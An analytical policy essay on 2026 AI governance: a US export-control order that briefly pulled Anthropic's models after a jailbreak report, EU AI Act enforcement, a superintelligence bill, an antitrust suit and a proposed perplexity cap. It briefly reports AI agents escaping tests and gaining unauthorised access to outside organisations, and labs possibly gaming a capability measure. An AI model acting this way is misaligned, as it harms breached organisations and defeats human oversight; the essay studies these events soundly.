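Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations, for defending computer networks.

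The letter, signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived on 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, or giving any foreign person access, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

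According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit.

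The government's supporters described something far more serious. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both versions and calls the facts murky. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. If weaker models could do the same thing, this jailbreak added little danger, but it still raised the question of what other jailbreaks might unlock. Anthropic itself also ran the tests that suggested the jailbreak was minor.

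Access came back in stages. On 26 June, a second letter let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The public got Fable 5 back the next day.

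In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to future models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and supply computing power for government research.

### An old power with a new meaning

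Commerce relied on two existing rules. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Such letters take effect at once, without the public comment that a new regulation normally requires. The government had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

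Lawyers doubted that using a model from abroad counts as exporting it. A user in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question gets text back, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on a server. The Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

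Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's most likely reply, that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology. A foreign laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But export rules already let a company give a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a program, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model a controlled release when the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing a compiled program one.

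No court ruled on whether officials had read the law correctly. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to cancel the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the company dropped the case once access returned. An order that lasts 18 days can easily end before a court rules on it, so officials remain free to interpret the law the same way again.

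The order had a larger effect on how the government makes rules for AI. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order proposing a voluntary system in which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the executive order explicitly disclaimed any power to require licences. A commentary in Just Security argued that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to impose compulsory licensing.

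After the letter to Anthropic, refusing to take part in the voluntary process looked riskier. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. S&P Global (2026) also reports his testimony that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that no such review was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments have a say in ordinary licence applications.

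Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in mid-October that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it. He called the result a de facto licensing system.

Congress has not changed the law, but companies have strong reasons to follow rules that the public can't read. Influence has shifted towards a few officials and the companies they talk to, and the rules can change faster because nobody else has to agree. At a hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that major policy increasingly takes the form of private letters to individual companies.

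AI was only part of the cause. The government had already used the same kind of letter for chips, and the administration was already in a separate legal dispute with Anthropic after the Pentagon stopped working with the company. Congress could still return the process to normal by passing a statute that sets out when the government may block a model and how a company can appeal. Rozenshtein recommends such a statute, and Anthropic says it wants one.

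Companies are now doing some of the rule-writing. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would have been useful in June, when the two sides disagreed about whether the finding mattered. But if officials adopt this one, the companies will have written the test for when the government should act against them.

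### The European Commission's route

The European Union made its rules first. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

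*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the first use of these powers, which concerned two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, Bot Mutiny, 2026).

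The companies may have a good defence, because OpenAI's agents escaped during tests and the Act may not cover research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue for such an exemption. Its drafters presumably expected tests to stay inside the laboratory, but if the lawyers are right, the Commission can regulate the finished product and not an experiment in which a model breaks into another company.

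*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or delay them until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. So far the Commission has used an existing power as the legislators intended and has made no new rule.

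### A bill, a lawsuit and an offer between rivals

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the magazine Reason, says the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Even a drastic ban would be an ordinary rule if Congress passed it. The department would do more to change how later rules are made, because it would be permanent and have its own staff and reasons to regulate.

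The bill had not become law by early December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and again urged a ban. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Casar has said his priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI to stop them from slowing AI development. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting slower development. The suit relies on existing competition law, and the plaintiffs face the same difficulty as those in the pricing cases, because executives who say similar things in public haven't necessarily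 agreed on anything. The suit was less than three months old in early December, and antitrust cases often take years.

It could matter well before any judgment, because the labs have started to discuss an agreement. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

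A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. (In practice it predicts tokens.) A model that gives the right word a probability of one in eight every time has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models score lower, so the agreement would set a floor.

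Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Such training can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting the next word of a newspaper. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because a laboratory near the limit could keep its model's perplexity above the floor while the model kept improving at everything else.

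So far there is a proposal and a friendly reply, but no agreement. If the labs reached one, rule-making would move to companies, which would set a limit that Congress has not. The plaintiffs would also have something much closer to an agreement among competitors than a few public remarks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The government may therefore decide how much rule-making companies can take over, even if it writes none of the rules itself.

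### Whether institutions have time to learn

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fast enough progress would stop institutions from learning in their usual way. Regulators normally wait for something to go wrong, try a rule and then revise it. They imagine the technological progress from 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, while people think and negotiate no faster than they did. At that pace, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would be over in little more than a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait until AI can help solve them, but argue that others would arrive too early for that, so people would have to build some institutions beforehand.

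The events of 2026 give an idea of how long governments take. The last column applies MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold speed to each delay.

| Step | Time taken | Equivalent progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| US order, from the models' release | 3 days | 1 month |
| Withdrawal of the order | 18 days | 6 months |
| First formal EU cases, at the earliest, from the July break-in | about 5 months | about 4 years |
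| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement | 5 years and 3 months | about 53 years |

The natural reply to MacAskill and Moorhouse is that a state can act in hours if it controls a chokepoint, a place that everything has to pass through. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amodei wrote of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" two days before the order. The order then took his newest models off the market in one evening.

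But Commerce could act that quickly partly because Congress had given it the power in 2018. The institution already existed, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, though Congress probably didn't have chatbots in mind. A broad power can cover a technology that nobody foresaw, but its limits are unclear. In June, that uncertainty led to a worldwide shutdown based on a doubtful reading of the word "export".

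Stopping a model was also much easier than deciding when to allow one. Settling a single dispute took 18 days. Writing a general framework took about two months, and the public still couldn't read it two months after that. Trial and error worked well enough in June because the government could undo a mistake, and customers lost a product for less than three weeks.

A government can't recall a model that anyone can download by writing to its maker, because other people already have copies. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls won't keep the most capable AI from spreading, but that Washington could regulate it better at home. AISI found that downloadable models are close behind the leading models at hacking, so control over one company's servers may give a government only a few months. That is plenty of time to issue an emergency order, but the Commission needs about that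 long just to open a case. By December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that broke into AISI's hardest test network, while the Commission was still reading letters about events in July.

AI could speed up some of this work. The AI Office could use a model to compare the companies' replies with their earlier documents in an afternoon, and officials could test a new safeguard with thousands of automated attacks overnight. Much of the remaining delay exists so that people can object. The SEC's proposal on the audit trail is open for comment for 66 days, more than three times as long as the export order lasted. Even if software drafted the proposal in an hour, investors would still need time to find out about it and decide whether it hurts them.

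Governments can shorten consultation periods, and a computer science conference rewrote its rules within one cycle partly because it consulted few people. Commerce issued its June order quickly for the same reason. It didn't seek public comment or the agreement of other departments, and it didn't need AI to leave them out. METR estimates that research at Anthropic is going about twice as fast as before, so officials will have more reasons to use such shortcuts. Each shortcut helps a government keep up with the technology by reducing the number of people who can influence the rules. Even if states can act in time, doing so this way may change how institutions evolve.

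All of these responses also depended on having a company to address. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, because it has offices, staff and bank accounts that a US court can reach. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had none of these, and the Commission sent its questions to OpenAI months later. The order is therefore no evidence about how a state would deal with an AI system that had escaped its owner, or with an owner who could safely ignore the law.

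The government also had little to lose in June, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models. If hospitals, banks and the Commerce Department itself had run on the model for five years, the same letter would have shut them down too. Even in June, Rozenshtein thought that officials wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole US AI industry.
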